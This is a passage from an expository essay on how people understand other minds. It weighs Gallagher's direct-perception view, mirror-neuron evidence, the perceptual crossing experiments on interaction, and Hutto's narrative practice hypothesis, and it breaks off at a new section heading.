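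Direct perception can be rich or poor. You might see only a hand moving from one point to another, or you might see someone reach for the cake. Gallagher calls perception "smart" when it takes in the reach as well as the movement, and he thinks our perception of other people is nearly always smart. He claims that in everyday life we mostly perceive people's emotions and intentions directly, without inference or simulation.

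Gallagher takes the idea from Scheler, who thought we see shame in a blush and entreaty in outstretched hands. Some of Scheler's opponents replied that this could not be perception, because perception consists only of physical sensations. Scheler told them to put their theory aside and attend to what they experience. Ludwig Wittgenstein similarly wrote that he does not "surmise" another person's fear but sees it, and he asked whether you look into yourself to recognise the fury in someone's face. Gallagher uses these remarks to argue against both of his rivals that we are not simulating, since we don't look into ourselves, or applying a theory, since we don't surmise.

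Natalie Duddington, another, less famous forerunner of the view, told the Aristotelian Society in London in 1918 that we know other minds as directly as we know physical things. Philosophers still discuss her paper, most recently in *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others Minds* (2025).

Gallagher accepts that people's behavior can be ambiguous, that they can hide things, and that what we perceive can mislead us. He adds that when we suspect someone is hiding something, it is usually because of something we perceived, such as a smile that fades too fast. In *Direct perception in the intersubjective context* (2008), he says that perception gives us sufficient information to understand others in most everyday encounters, but elsewhere he says only that it gives us a significant amount. Krueger and Overgaard defend direct perception in *Seeing Subjectivity* but think that "sufficient" goes too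 far. When you deal with strangers in an unfamiliar place, or wonder about someone's motives, you often need more than you can see.

### Is a smile part of the joy?

You could see joy in a smile in two ways. The smile might be a sign of joy, which you have learned to read so well that you see the joy at once, as a fluent reader sees words and hardly notices the letters. Or the smile might be part of the joy, so when you see the smile, you see some of the joy.

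Krueger and Overgaard argue that anyone who believes in direct perception should choose the second option. If a smile is only an effect of joy, they say, then the joy stays hidden and we see only behaviour. They also reject a compromise proposed by the philosopher Joel Smith. When you look at a tomato, you see only the front, but you experience a whole tomato, with a back. Smith thinks we experience another person's misery in the same way when we see only her frown. But you can see the back of a tomato by walking round it, and you can't see a person's misery that way. Smith answers that her later behaviour can confirm her misery, but then we still see only behaviour. Roelofs (2017), in *Seeing the Invisible*, accepts this consequence and holds that we perceive other people's minds as having a side we cannot see.

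The evidence that expressions are parts of emotions comes mainly from people who cannot make facial expressions. People with Möbius syndrome are born with paralysed faces, and some of them describe their emotions as faint. One man said he thinks happy or thinks sad, without really feeling it. A woman with the condition felt emotions more strongly after she copied gestures she had seen on holiday in Spain. Krueger, in *Direct Social Perception*, adds the case of a man whose face was temporarily paralysed by Bell's palsy. He described an "emotional limbo" that lifted over several months as his face recovered. Joshua Davis and colleagues reported in 2010 that people who had received Botox, which weakens the facial muscles, experienced less intense emotions.

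The personal accounts come from a handful of people and mostly describe weaker feelings rather than missing ones. All of this evidence also fits the simpler idea that smiling strengthens joy without being part of it. Krueger compares removing the expression to removing an engine's spark plugs, but an engine also stops without petrol, which is not part of the engine. To tell whether an expression is part of an emotion or only a cause of it, we would first need an account of what belongs to an emotion, which these studies do not provide.

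The philosopher Pierre Jacob argues that this version of direct perception leads to behaviourism, the view that mental states are nothing more than patterns of behaviour. He reasons that if an expression constitutes the emotion, the emotion is only behaviour, and if it doesn't, we see only behaviour. Krueger and Overgaard reply that we can see an emotion by seeing part of it, just as tourists see an iceberg by seeing its tip. The emotion can also have parts that only the person herself can feel.

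This also answers a worry of Ken Aizawa's. Some surgical patients have been fully conscious and in great pain while a drug paralysed them, so their pain did not consist in behaviour. If the expression is only part of a mental state, we should expect the rest to continue without it.

William McNeill raises a harder question, whether seeing part of an emotion is enough to see the emotion. You can see a few trees that belong to a wood without seeing the wood. Krueger, following Overgaard, answers that it depends on the part. A visitor who has seen the main buildings of the University of Exeter has seen the university, but one who has seen only a pebble there has not. He thinks expressions are more like the buildings, because an emotion is so diminished without them. This seems too strong for an emotion like anger, since most people have sat through a meeting furious but straight-faced.

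Even if a frown is part of someone's anger, that does not explain how you know she is angry, since an actress can frown in the same way without being angry. Krueger and Overgaard accept that you might see someone's disgust but mistake it for sadness. The iceberg analogy therefore describes what there is to see, but not how we recognise it, which is what theory theory and simulation theory try to explain.

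### Mirror neurons

Some simulation theorists believe that findings in neuroscience settle this question in their favour. Mirror neurons, first found in monkeys, are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Parts of the human brain also respond in both cases. The neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese thinks this is unconscious simulation. In his view, when you watch the woman reach for the keys, your brain runs some of the processes it would run if you were reaching for them yourself, and so you understand what she is doing. Goldman calls this low-level mindreading.

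Gallagher replies that this is not simulation as simulation theorists define it. Using your own mind as a model requires some control over the model, but mirror neurons are set off by the other person's action and are not under your control. Simulation also requires pretence, since you treat your own states as if they were someone else's. That means distinguishing yourself from the other person, but mirror neurons respond whether you act or she does, so their activity doesn't indicate who is acting. Gallagher concludes that this activity, along with activity in the visual areas of the brain, is part of perceiving an action rather than a simulation that follows the perception.

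The point about control is weaker than the point about pretence, because a flight simulator that switched itself on whenever a plane passed overhead would still be simulating. But Goldman no longer requires either control or pretence for low-level simulation. He now counts a process as simulation if it produces a state in you that matches the other person's.

Gallagher gives a good counterexample to this. Suppose you see someone pick up an insect and obviously enjoy it, while you feel disgusted and make a gesture of pushing it away. Neither your feelings nor your movements match the other person's, yet you understand what they are doing and that they like it, which is what disgusts you. Gallagher also cites evidence that mirror neurons sometimes respond to an action with the pattern for a complementary action, or for the one likely to come next.

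The insect example shows that you can understand a feeling without sharing it. It is a weaker objection to unconscious matching, because your disgust and your gesture are little evidence of what your motor system did in the first fraction of a second. Your motor system may have matched the grasp before you felt disgust. To explain how you understand the enjoyment, Goldman would have to say that you briefly and unconsciously matched a pleasure you find repellent, which is possible but needs evidence.

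Mirror activity is probably not enough by itself for us to know what someone intends. In a well-known 2005 experiment, Marco Iacoboni and colleagues showed people films of a hand picking up a cup. In some films the table was laid for tea, which suggested that the person was going to drink. In others, crumbs and empty cups suggested that the person was clearing up. Activity in brain areas associated with mirror neurons differed between the two, and the researchers concluded that these areas register the intention as well as the movement.

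Lavelle asks where the information about tea came from. She imagines a visitor from a society where people throw the first cup over their shoulder. He sees the same table and hand, but he should expect something different. His brain must therefore draw on what he knows about tea parties, and Lavelle thinks this takes inference. Gallese answers that brain scans show no sign of a separate mechanism supplying the context. Lavelle replies that if the mirror system handles the context itself, then the inference takes place in that system. Gallagher can accept part of this, since he says that mirror neurons are probably not sufficient for perceiving intentions.

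### Unconscious inference

The tea party leads to the most serious objection to direct perception, that unconscious inference could produce exactly the same experience. Lavelle, who develops this objection most fully, distinguishes a weak claim, that we experience other people's feelings and intentions immediately, from a strong claim, that the processes behind this experience involve nothing like a theory. Theory theorists can accept the weak claim, because their theory was always about the processes. Gallagher makes both claims. He says that even below the level of awareness, there is no extra step that would count as a simulation or an inference.

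Theories can change what people see. Astronomers saw Uranus as a star for years, until William Herschel noticed that it did not move like one. They then began to see a planet, though the light reaching their eyes was the same as before. Lavelle thinks a theory of mind could similarly affect how we see people, so that anger looks obvious to us only because we already have a theory of what anger is.

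She also argues, following Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, that perception always needs inference. A pattern of light that comes from a car could also come from a model car, so the brain has to settle on the most likely explanation. With people it has to do this twice, first to work out that Bob is picking up a cup, and then to work out whether he wants to drink from it, throw it at someone or put it away.

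Other critics reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Jacob holds that an emotion causes a person's expression, and that we infer the emotion from the expression. Shannon Spaulding argues that theory theory and simulation theory describe unconscious mechanisms, which no description of experience can reveal, so direct perception does not compete with them. One can even accept both direct perception and theory theory, as Peter Carruthers does. Elijah Chudnoff, in *Epistemic Elitism and Other Minds*, lists him among recent defenders of the idea that we perceive mental states, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thinks that folk psychology comes from an innate, implicit theory of mind.

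Krueger and Overgaard argue that we see emotions rather than infer them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. An inference should be easier to correct, because you can stop drawing a conclusion once you know it is false. Similarly, if someone tells you that a woman who looks angry in a photograph is an actress following instructions, you will stop believing that she is angry, but she will still look angry. Krueger and Overgaard conclude that you see the anger in her face. If you turn the photograph upside down, you may have to note the angle of the eyebrows and work out what it means, which is much more like inferring.

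This is a good argument against the idea that we reason from our general beliefs to the conclusion that a face is angry, but it does not rule out an inference that our general beliefs cannot influence. Many theory theorists think mindreading happens in a module that draws inferences without access to most of what the person knows. Fodor and Pylyshyn think that vision also draws unconscious inferences, so on their view the persistence of the Müller-Lyer illusion is not evidence against inference. Krueger and Overgaard also concede that what you know about the woman might make her look vengeful or hateful instead of angry, though they doubt that anything could make her look happy.

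Krueger adds that people may notice no leap from behaviour to mental states because they make none. That is true, but someone who made the leap unconsciously would not notice it either. In answer to Spaulding, he says that the direct perception account is not meant to describe unconscious mechanisms, and that careful descriptions of experience can still help scientists decide which mechanisms to look for. This reply is reasonable, but it defends only the weak claim and leaves theory theorists free to explain the mechanisms.

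Gallagher's own reply is bolder. He grants that the unconscious processes are complex, but denies that this makes them inferences. He also thinks we perceive much more than a bare movement. We see Bob pick up the cup at a table laid for tea, in a certain manner and with a certain expression, and we have been at such tables before. This leaves far fewer possibilities open than Lavelle's example suggests. But the visitor who throws his tea has the same table in front of him, so past experience must contribute a great deal, and the two disagree about whether that contribution is skill, as Gallagher holds, or inference, as Lavelle does.

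Their disagreement is partly about the word "inference". If every process that gets from light to an object is an inference, then we infer tomatoes as well as feelings, and other people's minds are no more hidden than tomatoes are. Lavelle herself says that theory theory does not have to treat mental states as unobservable. Gallagher is therefore right that we need not assume minds are hidden, though he has not shown that we perceive them without using a theory. Some defend the stronger conclusion. Neufeld, for example, argues from recent work on perception that we perceive some mental states without inference. In *On Direct Social Perception*, Spaulding suggests a more modest reading, on which perception gives us basic beliefs about other people's mental states, meaning beliefs not based on other beliefs. You could know in this way that a friend is angry, whatever processes in your brain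 produced the belief.

### What evidence would help?

Whether we understand others through a theory of mind or a perceptual skill is more than a question of wording. A theory would supply general principles, while a perceptual skill might consist only of many learned connections between situations, movements and what usually follows. The two should therefore lead to different responses when something changes.

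Suppose you tell people that everyone at this table throws their first cup of tea over their shoulder. You then track their eyes as a hand closes on the cup, before they have time to think. If they look towards the shoulder straight away, what you told them is already affecting how they take in the action, which looks like inference. If they look there only after seeing it happen several times, that looks more like a trained skill. But a module might also be slow to change, so a slow result would not rule out theory theory.

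A better test would separately vary what a person wants and what she has seen, then measure observers' fastest responses to combinations they have never met. Observers who use general principles could deal with these at once, but those who rely on learned connections should struggle. The study with the bear and the mouse varied what the bear had seen, and adults' eye movements reflected this. But the bear always wanted the same thing, so the study could not show whether the adults were combining a belief with a desire.

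### Can we see what someone believes?

Gallagher's claim is most doubtful when he applies it to beliefs. In a passage from 2005 that Lavelle quotes, he says that what we might call a person's belief or desire "is expressed directly in their behaviour". Herschbach (2015), in *Direct Social Perception and Dual Process Theories of Mindreading*, notes that philosophers usually limit direct perception to intentions and emotions. Unlike joy, the belief that it is raining has no typical look. A man who believes it is raining may take an umbrella, or he may run outside without one because he loves the rain, so his behaviour reveals his belief only to someone who already knows what he wants.

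The best case for saying that we can see a belief comes from an experiment that Krueger and Overgaard cite as evidence about intentions. In 1983, Sverker Runeson and Gunilla Frykholm showed people films of an actor lifting a box, in which only patches of light on the moving figure were visible. Viewers could judge how heavy the box was and, from the actor's movements before the lift, how heavy he expected it to be. They could also tell when he was only pretending that it was heavy. An expectation about the box is at least close to a belief, because it represents the box as having a certain weight and can be wrong.

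The viewers may still have inferred the actor's expectation from his movement. Even if they saw it, it was visible because it controlled how he braced himself for the lift, and few beliefs affect movement in this way. The belief that yoghurt is healthy, for example, does not control how anyone holds a spoon.

You can sometimes see a person's belief when it turns out to be false. When the woman reaches for the hook and finds her keys gone, her face and her empty hand show that she expected them to be there. Gallagher would say that you see this in the whole situation, including the hook. But her surprise comes only after she has reached. To explain the reach while it is happening, you have to rely, as the infants did, on some record of what she has seen.

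Hutto is more cautious, preferring to say that another person's state of mind directly moves us rather than that we perceive it. De Bruin and de Haan agree with him in *Enactivism & Social Cognition*. This claim fits his view that infants respond to attitudes without attributing them, and he does not have to explain how a belief could be visible. On his account, though, responding to people in this way does not by itself tell us why they act.

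We usually find out what people believe because they tell us. Scheler included this in his list of things we perceive, saying that we are acquainted with the tenor of someone's thoughts in the sound of his words. If the woman says "I left them on the hook", you understand her as immediately as you would a smile, and you may hear in her voice how sure she is. But you learn from the words where she thinks the keys are, and you would learn the same thing from a note on the door.

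## Is interaction part of understanding, or only a help to it?

You can see a feeling in someone's face through a window or at the cinema, without interacting with her. Direct perception therefore gives interaction no special place in understanding. In *Participatory Sense-Making* (2007), Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo complained that Gallagher recognised the importance of interaction but had not worked out what it does. In *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?* (2010), De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher argue that what happens between two people can be part of their understanding, and can even replace mechanisms inside their heads.

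### Three roles

They distinguish three roles that one thing can play in another, such as a waltz. A contextual factor affects the waltz when it varies, as the slipperiness of the floor does. An enabling condition is something the waltz could not happen without, such as the lessons the dancers once took. A constitutive element, such as the steps, is part of the waltz itself, and all the constitutive elements together are the waltz. An enabling condition can be over years before the waltz begins, as the lessons may be, but the steps have to occur during it.

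Suppose that during the waltz you realise your partner is tired. If dancing with her made this a little easier or harder to realise, the interaction was contextual. If you could never have realised it without dancing with her, the interaction was enabling. The bold claim is that the interaction can itself be part of realising that she is tired.

Hardly anyone disputes that interaction often plays the contextual role. Being involved can hinder understanding as well as help it. Overgaard and Michael (2015), in *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research*, cite evidence that people recognise joy and anger more readily in a face that is looking at them, but fear and sadness more readily in one looking away. They add that in a heated argument, a bystander may notice that one person is sad before the other person does.

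Gallagher's opponents also accept that interaction helps children learn to understand people. Gopnik and Meltzoff think games of mutual imitation are important in building a child's theory of mind. Brian Scholl and Alan Leslie, who believe in an innate module, say that social interaction triggers and tunes it. Goldman cites evidence that playing together improves children's mindreading more than pretending alone. Interaction theorists therefore seem to need the claim that interaction is part of understanding if they are to say something about interaction that their rivals cannot.

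### What counts as an interaction

De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher define social interaction narrowly, so that it excludes cases such as people warming each other at a crowded bus stop. It requires a coupling, meaning that at least two agents affect each other. The agents must also regulate this coupling together, and the regulation and the coupling must influence each other in a way that tends to keep the encounter going. The encounter may increase or reduce what the agents can do, but it must not destroy their autonomy.

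An encounter can keep itself going even when neither person wants it to. De Jaegher and Di Paolo describe two people who meet in a narrow corridor, step aside in the same direction, then both step back and block each other again. Each sidestep leaves them face to face, which makes another matching sidestep more likely. Both people want to get past, so you could not predict the result from their intentions alone.

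An autonomous system, in the technical sense used here, consists of processes that depend on one another and together keep the system in existence, as the processes in a living body do. In a waltz, the autonomy requirement means that each dancer must keep acting for herself. If the follower goes limp and her partner carries her round the floor, he is dealing with an object and the two are no longer interacting. De Jaegher and Di Paolo say that interaction also ends when coercion or torture completely breaks the victim's autonomy.

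### Making sense together

The definition comes from enactivism, the view that cognition is something a living creature does as it deals with a world that matters to it, rather than the building of an accurate picture in its head. Enactivists call this activity sense-making. When people interact, they tend to coordinate their movements, often without trying. In one experiment, pairs of people swung pendulums and tried not to synchronize, but they still drifted towards the same rhythm when they could see each other.

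De Jaegher and Di Paolo argue that people make sense of things by moving and speaking, so when two people coordinate their movements, they can also coordinate their sense-making. Each then affects what the situation means to the other, and they may arrive at a meaning that neither would have reached alone. De Jaegher and Di Paolo call this participatory sense-making, and it comes in degrees. At one end, the other person only slightly alters what you would have thought anyway. Further along, someone points to the keys you are looking for, and at the far end the two of you share the whole activity.

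Fuchs and De Jaegher (2009), in *Enactive Intersubjectivity*, describe the bodily side of interaction, including how people pick up each other's feelings and coordinate their gestures, facial expressions and voices. They contrast this with theorising and simulating, which they regard as one person's attempts to grasp another's state at a single moment. In their view, understanding develops from moment to moment as two people interact.

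One of De Jaegher and Di Paolo's examples is a real conversation over a video link with a short delay. A woman praises a presentation, hears nothing, and adds that it was good if you like that kind of work. The other person answers that someone has to do it. The delay caused the silence, but the woman took it for disagreement, and they ended up with a less favorable opinion than either may have started with.

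This is a good example of an interaction changing what people say and perhaps what they think. But the first speaker still had to interpret the silence, and a theory theorist could explain how she did it. De Jaegher and Di Paolo later agreed that the misunderstanding came from interpretation as well as interaction. To show that interaction can replace something in people's heads, they needed a case in which two people succeed together at something neither can do alone.

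### Finding someone on a line

In an experiment on what they call perceptual crossing, Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009), in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, asked how people recognise another person from very little information. According to *PCE simulation toolkit* (2023), the design is based on Murray and Trevarthen's test with live and recorded mothers. The newer experiment removes the faces and voices.

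Lenay and Stewart (2012), in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*, describe the procedure in detail. Two blindfolded people sit in separate rooms, each with a computer mouse. Each person moves the mouse left and right to move a small sensor along the same invisible line, whose ends join to make a loop. Whenever a person's sensor meets something, that person feels a touch on a finger of the other hand. The touch is either on or off and always feels the same.

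Each person can meet the partner's sensor, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that copies the partner's sensor's movements exactly, at a set distance from it. When the two sensors meet, both people feel a touch. When a person touches the partner's shadow, only that person feels it. The participants knew there would be a moving object as well as a partner, but not how the two were connected. The researchers asked them to click the mouse whenever they thought they had met their partner.

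Ten pairs took part. The results, as Lenay and Stewart report them, were:

| What the person had just touched | Share of clicks | Share of all touches | Clicks relative to touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 66% | 52% | 1.26 |
| Partner's shadow | 23% | 15% | 1.51 |
| Fixed object | 11% | 33% | 0.33 |

Two-thirds of the clicks were correct, but people don't seem to have distinguished their partner from the shadow. The last column shows that they were about four times as likely to click after touching something that moved as after touching the fixed object, but no more likely after touching their partner than after touching the shadow. They clicked on their partner more often than on the shadow only because they touched their partner more often.

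This happens because when you feel a touch and then lose it, you go back to find it again. If you touched your partner's sensor, your partner felt it too and also turns back, so you keep meeting. If you touched the shadow, your partner felt nothing and moves on, taking the shadow away. The fixed object stays where it is, but you soon notice this and lose interest.

Each person therefore needed only a crude rule, which was to click after several touches in quick succession from something that moved. This rule does not distinguish a partner from a shadow. If your partner happens to be going back and forth over another object at the right distance from you, the shadow goes back and forth over you, and you will probably click. This seldom happens, because only two people searching for each other tend to keep each other in the same place.

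### Later versions

Lenay and Stewart then gave each object its own sound, a car horn, a lorry horn or a bicycle bell, and asked 20 people to work out which sound belonged to which object. They got all three right in 60 of 80 attempts, compared with about 13 expected from guessing. By the last of four sessions, 17 of the 20 succeeded. Because people could now tell the objects apart, they could notice that one object responded to being touched, and individuals could do what only the pair had done before.

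In *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014) returned to identical touches but asked the two people to cooperate. *Time-Series Analysis of Embodied Interaction*, which reanalyses the data, reports that 17 pairs each did fifteen one-minute trials. Each person could click only once per trial. Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues (2016) report in *Joint Perception of a Shared Object* that participants now clicked mostly on their partners and did distinguish them from the shadows. Often both clicked correctly within a short time of each other, though neither knew that the other had clicked. In those trials they had also tended to take turns moving.

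Another version with similar equipment, *The Feeling Is Mutual* (2020), found that people had a clearer experience of their partner's presence when each had recognised the other, but not when only one had. This suggests the experience depends on something mutual, but two people who recognise each other have probably also had longer or livelier contact, which might make the experience clearer for each of them separately.

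Deschamps and colleagues added an object that both people could touch, and asked 24 participants to decide whether their partner could also feel each thing they felt. Success depended on how well the partners coordinated their movements. The task resembles a very simple form of infants' joint attention.

The original explanation, that two people searching for each other hold each other in place, does not always account for as much of the result. In *Sensitivity to Social Contingency in Adults with High-Functioning Autism* (2018), participants met their partner about 96 times on average, the shadow 86 times and the fixed object 62 times. The gap between partner and shadow was much smaller than in the first experiment, where people touched their partner more than three times as often as the shadow.

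Researchers have recently looked mostly for new kinds of data. *An open-source perceptual crossing device for investigating brain dynamics during human interaction* (2024) presents equipment for studying the brain activity of both people during the task. In *Dancing together in virtual space*, Wagemann, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2025) collected participants' descriptions of what they did and felt. Such data may show in more detail how people find each other, but the argument about constitution is about how to interpret what they do.

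### A cause or a part?

De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher took the first experiment as evidence that interaction can constitute social cognition. Michael and Overgaard (2012), in *Interaction and social cognition*, think that interaction only provides scaffolding, by making each person's task easier. They point out that people who clicked on the shadow made the same judgement when nobody was responding to them. They argue that interaction therefore cannot be part of how people reached that judgement, and that it only gave them more chances to apply their crude rule to the right object.

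An enactivist might answer that what matters is how people reach the correct judgement, and that they were mostly correct because of the interaction. Overgaard and Michael reply with a thought experiment in which each person gets an electric shock on moving too far from the partner. The shocks would also produce a high share of correct clicks, but nobody would call them part of anyone's understanding.

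The comparison is not quite fair to the enactivists, because a machine that gives shocks at the right moments must already contain information about where the partner is. In the real experiment, nothing contains that information at the start, and the partner is separated from the shadow only because two people keep turning back towards each other. Their interaction achieves what a cleverer individual might have worked out in her head. In that modest sense it replaces an individual mechanism, and the pair's success is poor evidence that either of them could tell a responsive partner from an unresponsive copy.

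But something can take the place of a mental process without being part of one. A cook who keeps salt and sugar in different-coloured jars doesn't need to taste them to tell them apart, but the jars are not part of her judgement that this is salt. Herschbach objects in general that enactivists have not clearly separated the conditions that enable a cognitive process from the elements that constitute it. They therefore risk concluding that something is part of a cognitive process because it is closely connected to it, a fallacy familiar from debates about whether minds extend beyond the head. He prefers to say that thinking goes on in individuals who are embedded in interactions.

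The wording of the 2010 paper makes this mistake easy. Overgaard and Michael quote its definition of a constitutive element as "part of the processes that produce" the phenomenon. That definition would also cover an oven, which is part of the process that produces a cake but not part of the cake. The paper also requires a constitutive element to be present at the same time as the phenomenon. This does not help much, since the dancers need air throughout the waltz, but the air is not part of the waltz.

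In *Enactivism is not interactionism* (2013), De Jaegher and Di Paolo say that critics have exaggerated their view. They claim that some forms of social understanding require interaction, not that interaction is enough to explain all of them, and they never meant to deny that individuals interpret each other. This fair correction answers the complaint that they leave individuals out. It does not answer Herschbach, though, because a form of understanding also requires its enabling conditions.

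The cooperative version doesn't clearly offer a better reply. A good run of touches reaches both participants at once, so you would expect them to click at about the same time even if each judged alone. In the same way, two friends who turn a corner from opposite sides will say hello at nearly the same moment, because each sees the other at nearly the same moment. The timing therefore doesn't establish that the two people recognise each other through a shared process, which is what Froese and his colleagues conclude. Deschamps and colleagues add that a strict individualist would have to treat the closeness of the clicks as a coincidence, but the shared run of touches could explain it. These participants could also tell partner from shadow, so the pair was no longer making up for something its members could not do.

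Overgaard and Michael concede that in the version with sounds, interaction does seem to be a constitutive element in detecting who is responding. But they think it is so only together with individual processes, since each person must still take in the sounds and use them. Deschamps and colleagues are less convinced, because the experimenters had already fixed which sound went with which object.

De Jaegher and Di Paolo's own example of a sponge illustrates the remaining dispute. You feel that a sponge is soft by squeezing it, so it is reasonable to count the squeezing as part of feeling the softness. The sponge's give under your fingers is what you feel, and most people would not count it as part of the feeling. Your movement back and forth over your partner's sensor is like the squeezing. Her answering movement could also be part of your recognising her, or it could be what you recognise.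 The enactivists need the first description, but none of these experiments supports it over the second.

The answer also depends on what interaction is supposed to be part of. Interaction is clearly part of the pair's finding each other, and theory theorists need not object to that. But the experiments show only that interaction can be a very important cause of one person's understanding of the other, not that it is part of that understanding. The understanding was also slight, because participants learned that someone was there but nothing about what that person wanted or why she was moving.

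### Interaction in the past and interaction now

The three roles have different consequences for people who are cut off from others. One hypothetical case is a lighthouse keeper who grew up in a large family and now sees nobody, but reads novels and old newspapers. Another is someone who has never exchanged a look, a gesture or a word with anyone, but has somehow learned to read.

If interaction is only contextual, both can understand the people they read about. They may be slower or make different mistakes. The keeper may do better because of her memories of a large family.

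If interaction is enabling, it matters when people need it. If they need it only while they are learning, the keeper still has the understanding she acquired, and the other reader never acquired it. Di Paolo and De Jaegher go further in *The interactive brain hypothesis* (2012), proposing that interactive experience and skills help the brain's social mechanisms to work even when no one else is present. On this view, the keeper still uses what she learned from other people whenever she reads, and her understanding might get worse if those skills faded. They accept that evidence could refute the hypothesis.

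Interaction is enabling in the strict sense only if understanding could not arise without it, which is hard to show. Studies of ordinary children show that interaction and understanding usually go together, but they cannot rule out another way to learn, because ordinary children always have people around them.

If interaction is constitutive of some kind of understanding, it has to be going on at the time. Neither the keeper nor the other reader can then have that kind of understanding while alone, and the keeper's childhood makes no difference. Both might have other kinds, since enactivists make the claim only for some cases. Some understanding clearly does not include present interaction, since children can pass the Sally-Anne test as onlookers and people in a theatre can see that a character is grieving.

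Suppose the keeper reads that a minister has resigned, and she can explain his reasons. This would show that present interaction is not part of that ability, but she might still have gained it by interacting with her family. To find out, we would have to see how well the other reader explained the same resignation.

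## How are stories supposed to build on bodily interaction?

Hutto and Gallagher accept that people's reasons seldom show in their behaviour, and that the abilities we develop in infancy, though still useful, do not reveal them. At an airport you might see that a young woman is about to board a flight to India, and perhaps that she is nervous, but not that she has been saving for two years or what she hopes to do when she arrives. Context helps to a limited extent. If a man reaches for a hammer beside a loose board, you can see that he means to nail it down. But if he is doing it at three in the morning, you will want to know more than you can learn by watching him.

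Hutto and Gallagher think narrative competence fills this gap. They claim that it and the embodied base are together enough to explain how adults understand others, with no general need for a theory of mind or simulation. They also claim that children can learn from stories because they already know how to engage with people.

### Why is Laura going to India?

Their main example is a woman called Laura. Suppose someone asks you why she is going to India, and all you know is that she is a young American college student. You might reason that such students often think of India as a romantic place where they could learn to meditate and have an adventure, so Laura probably wants that too. This explanation combines a belief with a matching desire, so it is a reason-explanation in the minimal sense. But you would give the same explanation for any other young American college student going to India.

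If you know Laura a little, you can make a better guess. Perhaps you have learned from her or her friends that she wants to help children in poor countries. You are still guessing, but your guess is based on what you know about her rather than about students in general.

If Laura has told you why she is going, or you can ask her, you don't need to guess. Hutto and Gallagher call her own explanation the most secure way to find out, though they admit she could be lying or deceiving herself. Hutto adds that guesses about other people's reasons tend to fail just when we most need them.

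Asking may be less reliable than they suggest. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. People can sincerely give reasons other than the ones they acted on. Still, those shoppers had no good reason to report, while someone flying to India has usually thought about why they are going.

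Hutto and Gallagher also use Laura against theory theory. They say that even when you know nothing about her personally, you rely on ordinary beliefs about students and India, which it would be odd to call a theory. This argument is inadequate, because theory theorists think the theory consists of general principles about beliefs, desires and actions, not beliefs about India. You rely on these principles even when Laura answers your question, since otherwise her wish to learn to meditate would not explain her flight.

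In his own paper, Hutto grants that beliefs and desires form a framework in which each has a role, but he denies that every such framework is a theory. Chess, for example, has rules that define what each piece can do, but it is a practice that people learn by joining in. He also points out that children understand desires before they understand beliefs, which would be strange if the concepts got their whole meaning from their places in one theory. By this stage the two sides agree on much of what adults know and disagree mainly about how adults come to know it.

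### Why a belief and a desire are not enough

Once you know what Laura believes and wants, you still have to judge whether it makes sense as her reason for going to India. Hutto and Gallagher say this means asking whether it would make sense for anyone to go for that reason, and whether it makes sense for Laura, given her character, plans and past.

Suppose a woman wants to help children and believes she can do so in India. If she has volunteered at a children's home since she was sixteen, going there is an obvious next step. If she has shown little interest in children and booked the flight the week her boyfriend left her, the same belief and desire explain much less, even if both are real. Hutto and Gallagher borrow a phrase from the philosopher David Velleman, who calls reasons "the elements of a possible storyline".

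A theory theorist could reply that the boyfriend matters only as evidence of another desire, such as a wish to get away. That may be right, but you would first have to know that a recent break-up is the kind of thing to ask about. Hutto thinks his rivals do not explain this skill. They describe how beliefs and desires produce actions "all else being equal", but not how we know when all else is not equal.

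Hutto's narrative practice hypothesis is meant to explain how children learn to combine beliefs and desires and apply them to a particular person in a particular situation. It is not meant to explain where the concept of belief comes from.

### What children learn from stories

Hutto's favourite example is *Little Red Riding Hood*. The girl wants her sick grandmother to feel better and thinks that a basket of treats will help, so she carries one through the woods. She then mistakes a wolf for her grandmother, realises what it is and runs away in fright. The child listening hears how beliefs and desires jointly lead to actions, and how false beliefs get people into trouble, without being told either as a principle. She hears the same in other stories, about characters who want other things. According to Hutto, she picks up what stays the same from story to story and how character, history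 and circumstances make a difference.

This is Hutto's answer to people who think that folk psychology must be largely innate because children never receive lessons in it. Goldman remarked that few children have mothers who recite its principles. Hutto replies that mothers don't have to, because stories already contain the pattern of belief, desire and action. You could replace "wants" and "thinks" with meaningless symbols and still find the pattern. He cites work showing that simple neural networks can learn grammatical structure from examples, and notes that this pattern is simpler than grammar.

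That is a good reply to Goldman, but it raises a problem for the layered view. If a simple pattern detector could extract the structure from the words, then children do not need bodily interaction to learn it. Bodily interaction would have to contribute something else, such as the skill of applying the structure to the people they meet. The same reasoning suggests that language models might also learn the structure from words.

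Hutto and Gallagher emphasize the role of the adult who tells the story. Adults put on voices, act out what the characters do, and add hints about their motives that are not in the book. They ask questions such as "Why do you think she did that?", correct the answers, and comment on whether a character's reasons were good. This teaches children what people ought to do, think and feel in various situations, which is a fair guide to what people will actually do.

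The evidence for this account is limited. Hutto says he has no precise figures on how many such stories children hear. He and Gallagher cite a 2002 study by Nicole Guajardo and Anne Watson, in which training with stories improved children's performance on false-belief tests, at least modestly. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the training came first. But Hutto argues that passing a false-belief test is not the same as understanding reasons, so the study measured the wrong thing for his purposes. It would be more useful to know whether children trained in this way became better at explaining why people do things, especially things unlike those in the stories.

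The hypothesis is also hard to test because Hutto counts gossip and casual talk about people as stories. By this standard, nearly every child plausibly gets enough stories, so it is difficult to find a child who doesn't.

*Narrative and Understanding Persons*, the 2007 volume in which Hutto's paper appeared, divides his proposal into two claims. The first is that explaining an action by reasons always means constructing a narrative, and the second is that children learn to do this by repeatedly encountering narratives with other people's support. Someone could accept the second claim without the first. Gopnik, for example, could say that stories supply some of the best evidence from which children construct their theory of mind. Even successful training studies therefore cannot decide between her view and Hutto's.

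Hutto also mentions a less usual route, in which some autistic people seem to have worked out explicit rules for understanding others and learned them by heart. He thinks this gives them a less fluent skill that is still close to folk psychology.

### What the child brings to the story

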